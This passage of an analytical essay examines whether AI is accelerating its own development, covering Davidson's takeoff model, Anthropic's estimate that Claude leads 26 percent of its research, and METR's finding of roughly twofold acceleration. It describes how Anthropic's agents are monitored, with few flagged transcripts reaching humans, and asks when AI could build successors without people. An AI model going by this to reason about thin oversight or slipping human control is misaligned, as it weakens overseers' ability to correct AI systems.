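Some experts still hold a view close to Szabo's. At a July 2025 workshop on the automation of AI research, held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, some participants expected a dramatic acceleration, while others saw a mundane extension of existing software tools. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* defines the automation of AI research as any use of AI that speeds up that research, which covers both a researcher asking a chatbot to tidy a script and a laboratory that runs itself. Tools have helped to make tools for decades, so the useful question is how much of the work they do.

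### Davidson's model: from 20 percent to 100

Tom Davidson, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, built a model around that question in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). He measured takeoff as the time between AI that could readily do 20 percent of the cognitive tasks in the economy, weighted by their economic value, and AI that could readily do all of them, which is about the point where Good's takeoff begins.

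In the model, the share of tasks that AI can do depends on the effective computing power used to train it, which is the amount of hardware multiplied by the efficiency of the software. People do the remaining tasks. As AI takes over more tasks, it contributes more to research on chips and software, and it enlarges the economy that pays for both. Both effects raise effective computing power, which lets AI do more tasks.

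Davidson's central guess was that the last stage needs about 10,000 times as much effective computing power as the first. If that power grows tenfold a year, the increase takes four years. If AI's help doubles the rate of growth halfway through, it takes three years, which is close to Davidson's median estimate. His model is more complicated than this, but the arithmetic shows why it predicts years rather than days.

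A simpler calculation shows when most of the acceleration would come. Suppose machines do a fixed share of the work instantly, and people do the rest at their old speed.

| Share of the work that machines do | Speed of the whole process |
|---|---|
| 20 percent | 1.25 times as fast |
| 50 percent | 2 times |
| 80 percent | 5 times |
| 90 percent | 10 times |
| 99 percent | 100 times |

Automating the first half of the work only doubles the speed, while going from 90 to 99 percent multiplies it by ten. A laboratory that automated its research at a steady rate would therefore see modest gains until near the end, when they would become much larger. In Davidson's model the change is less abrupt, because a researcher can partly make up for a scarce resource with a plentiful one. For example, if AI can run experiments easily but can't judge which are worth running, it can run more of them.

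This process is semiautomatic by construction, since people still have something to do until AI reaches 100 percent. The forecast depends heavily on its inputs, and nobody knows whether the gap is a factor of 10,000 or of ten. However, laboratories can measure how much of their own research AI does.

### The share of research that Claude leads

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, published such a measurement on 17 September 2026. In *AI is now building AI*, Raj reports that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February.

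"Led" refers to level AL4 on a scale devised by the research organisation Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of the task under supervision after a person gives it a general instruction. The 26 percent covers work at AL4 or higher, and more than 90 percent was at AL3 or higher. At AL5 an AI would find a problem, decide what to do, develop and test a solution, and put it into use by itself. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic had not reached that level in any of the work it measured.

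By this measure almost all of Anthropic's research was semiautomatic in August, and none of it was autonomous. The figure is rough, though. Anthropic worked it out from internal records such as Slack messages, and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the company acknowledges there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI's own work carries a risk.

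The share of work that Claude leads can also overstate the share of people it has replaced, because some of that work would not otherwise have been done. If people lead 74 tasks at a laboratory, and the laboratory then gets Claude to lead 26 more that nobody would have bothered with before, Claude leads 26 percent of the work but has replaced no one. The same problem applies to the share of code that Claude writes, which Anthropic put at more than 80 percent in May, because people produce more code when it takes less effort.

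The figure also can't be compared with Davidson's 20 percent, which refers to tasks across the whole economy. Anthropic measured one kind of work in one company, where the staff know the tool unusually well.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released a different kind of evidence in the same month. Help Net Security, a news site, reported that OpenAI's agents still needed human intervention in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully. (An agent is an AI program that carries out a series of steps by itself.) This comes closer to testing whether the next step could happen without a person, because those tasks would presumably have failed or gone wrong without the intervention. But nobody had to step in for nearly half of the successes, an intervention could be a one-line hint or an afternoon's work, and the percentage leaves out the tasks that failed.

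### How much faster the models are improving

Shares of work don't measure how much faster research is going. The most detailed outside evidence on the speedup is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI systems. Its staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR* (2026), although Anthropic supplied its models free for the work.

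METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies only to well-specified tasks, and METR wrote that it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

The estimate rests largely on an Anthropic index that combines scores on many benchmarks. The index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If that is right, Anthropic made about two years' worth of progress, at the old rate, in one year. Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR got 1.4 when it included models from every developer. To explain the difference, it suggested that the scores of Anthropic's older models may have been too low, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors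 do.

The result also depends on models that the public can't use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three unreleased models that finished training between July and October. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi says he thinks these internal models defeat the argument that there was one jump in the spring and no change in the underlying rate. Someone who looked only at released models, he says, could still make that argument.

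UberTool was supposed to work in much the same way, by keeping its best tools to itself and using them to improve its own developers. But Anthropic sells much more than minor patents, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public while METR was doing its research. Companies that sell shares talk about return on investment, which Yudkowsky would have taken as a sign that they didn't really believe in a plan like UberTool's.

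### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

A company's pace can also increase because it hires more people, buys more computers or has a lucky year. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 percent, but was substantially uncertain about this, and thought that other causes had probably contributed in late 2025.

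Anthropic's statements were more cautious, and they changed over the year. In February the company judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't easily do the job of a junior researcher. Most of Anthropic's tests had become too easy to be informative, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, as METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out. Even if Anthropic had picked the 16 at random and all of them had agreed, about one in six of its employees could have disagreed with that judgment.

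In August Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this statement with the private version of the same document, which METR had read. The private version gave a central estimate of just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the overall speed-up exceeded 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In September Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which describes the model's abilities and risks, still reported no sustained doubling of progress due to AI. According to thezvi, the card put the speed-up at a factor of 1.5 or more.

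These claims conflict less than they seem to, because METR's factor of two covers every cause of the acceleration and Anthropic's covers only AI. If the pace went from 1 to 2 and AI supplied 80 percent of the increase, AI alone raised it to 1.8, which falls short of a doubling by much less than METR's margin of error. Whether the number is 1.8 or 2.1 matters much less for whether people are still needed than for company policy, where a conclusion can depend partly on where a threshold is set. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, agrees that the catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

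The employees' own estimates are far higher. In informal polls and interviews, people using the most capable internal model said they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. That was double what they had reported a few months earlier, when they were using Claude Mythos 5.

One possible reason for the gap between 12 and 2 is that people overestimate how much a tool helps them, especially if they compare themselves with an imaginary day of doing the same tasks by hand. Another is that much of the process doesn't speed up when the people do. If 55 percent of it goes 12 times as fast and the other 45 percent doesn't change, the whole process goes about twice as fast. On that assumption, doubling the employees' productivity from 6 to 12 would have raised the overall speed only from 1.8 to 2, and making them infinitely productive would raise it to 2.2.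 Yudkowsky's typewriter example illustrates the same limit. A third possible reason is that METR's factor describes a whole year, while the 12 describes the end of it.

### Where the work waits for people

At Anthropic, the slow part of programming has shifted from writing code to having people review it. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that this happened as Claude produced more code, and that the company calls it a textbook case of Amdahl's law.

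Suppose an engineer spends four days writing a change and a colleague spends one day checking it. If Claude writes the change in a few minutes, the job takes about one day instead of five. If the company then asks for five times as many changes, the reviewers have five times as much to read, and the company has to hire more of them, let another AI do the reviewing, or accept less careful checks. Hiring keeps people in the loop at a growing cost. Under the other two options, people remain formally responsible for code they understand less and less.

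Supervision of the agents is already largely automated. In August about 30,000 of them were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any given time. An automatic monitor checks each action before the agent carries it out, and it blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system examines the records afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reach a human.

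Business Today reports that one or two in every thousand transcripts are flagged, which implies a total of 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. People read 50 of these through this channel, or about one in every one or two million, though whoever assigned a task presumably also looks at the result. The work doesn't wait for anyone to read the 50 transcripts. Their readers matter for safety because they could discover a problem and stop it, but they aren't part of the loop in the way that a code reviewer is.

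People's other main contribution is deciding what to do. In a reply reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, summarised METR's findings by saying that AI was speeding up research but couldn't yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own. In the terms of the 2008 debate, AI now does some of the thinking as well as the typing, but not all of it. Atkins had expected roughly this order in 2002, with choosing and assembling components automated first and finding good abstractions much later.

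Anthropic has described a future in which the division stays like this. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* summarises three scenarios that the company published in June. In one, progress stalls, and in another, AI designs its successors entirely by itself. Anthropic placed itself on the path between these two, where efficiency keeps rising but people keep control of the direction, and a company of 100 can do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000.

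If this continued, it would be a semiautomatic takeoff on a scale that Engelbart never suggested. By the arithmetic in the table above, a hundredfold or thousandfold gain per person also requires automating nearly everything except the choice of direction. At 99.9 percent automation, a hundred people would be directing work that used to occupy 100,000, and they probably could not follow enough of it to direct it well.

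### Does the acceleration feed itself?

Yudkowsky's optimising compiler makes itself 50 percent faster once, but cannot improve itself further. AI that doubles the speed of research might be similar. Progress would stay twice as fast, which is a large change, but it would not keep accelerating. In a self-sustaining process, faster research would produce better models, which would speed up research again, and so on.

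METR's benchmark estimate can't distinguish these cases, because it compares one rate before October 2025 with one rate after it. A single rise could be the whole effect or the first step of several. Other evidence suggests that the effect was still growing in the autumn. METR thought that AI's contribution had increased over time, the employees' estimate of their productivity doubled within months, and the share of work that Claude leads rose from almost nothing to a quarter in half a year. All three could level off, and the last two are soft measures, but none looks like the one-time gain from running a compiler once.

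Steady growth in AI's contribution wouldn't prove that the loop can run without people. As with Yudkowsky's seed AI, machines can do most of the improving in a process that still fades out when people stop contributing. METR's guess of 80 percent can't settle this, because it refers to the acceleration and not to total progress.

The outcome depends on what happens to the part of the work that hasn't sped up. METR reported that it saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further progress, and some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. If so, the 45 percent in the illustration will shrink and the ceiling of 2.2 will rise. Szabo's objection is a reason to doubt this, because a laboratory whose researchers have ideas 12 times as fast doesn't have 12 times as many chips to test them on. Anthropic still buys its chips and electricity from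 other companies, as Engelbart did. But far more of the progress now comes from software and research methods than in 1968, and a laboratory can improve those itself.

Outsiders can't check the argument about bottlenecks, because Anthropic redacted it. METR states that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic explained that this information could help other developers go faster, and McCandlish called the redactions a trade-off that made METR's work harder to verify. The explanation is plausible, and it suggests that Anthropic expects competitors could use its insights. If so, its lead may last only as long as it can keep them secret, which in Hanson's examples was never very long.

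The intervals between models give a rough idea of how quickly each model could help build the next. The three unreleased models finished training in July, in August or September, and in September or October, so a new one arrived every month or two. A model finished in August can't have contributed much to a training run that was nearly over by then, so the full effect of one model on the next probably takes longer than a month or two to appear. Thezvi thinks a naive extrapolation puts AI that builds its successors without human help less than a year away. This assumes that the remaining work is no harder to automate than the work already done, and Engelbart made a similar assumption about typewriters.

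A more direct test would be to keep the number of researchers and computing power constant and see whether the pace still rises from one model to the next. No laboratory is known to have tried this, and one that is hiring and buying chips as fast as it can would have to slow down somewhat to do so.
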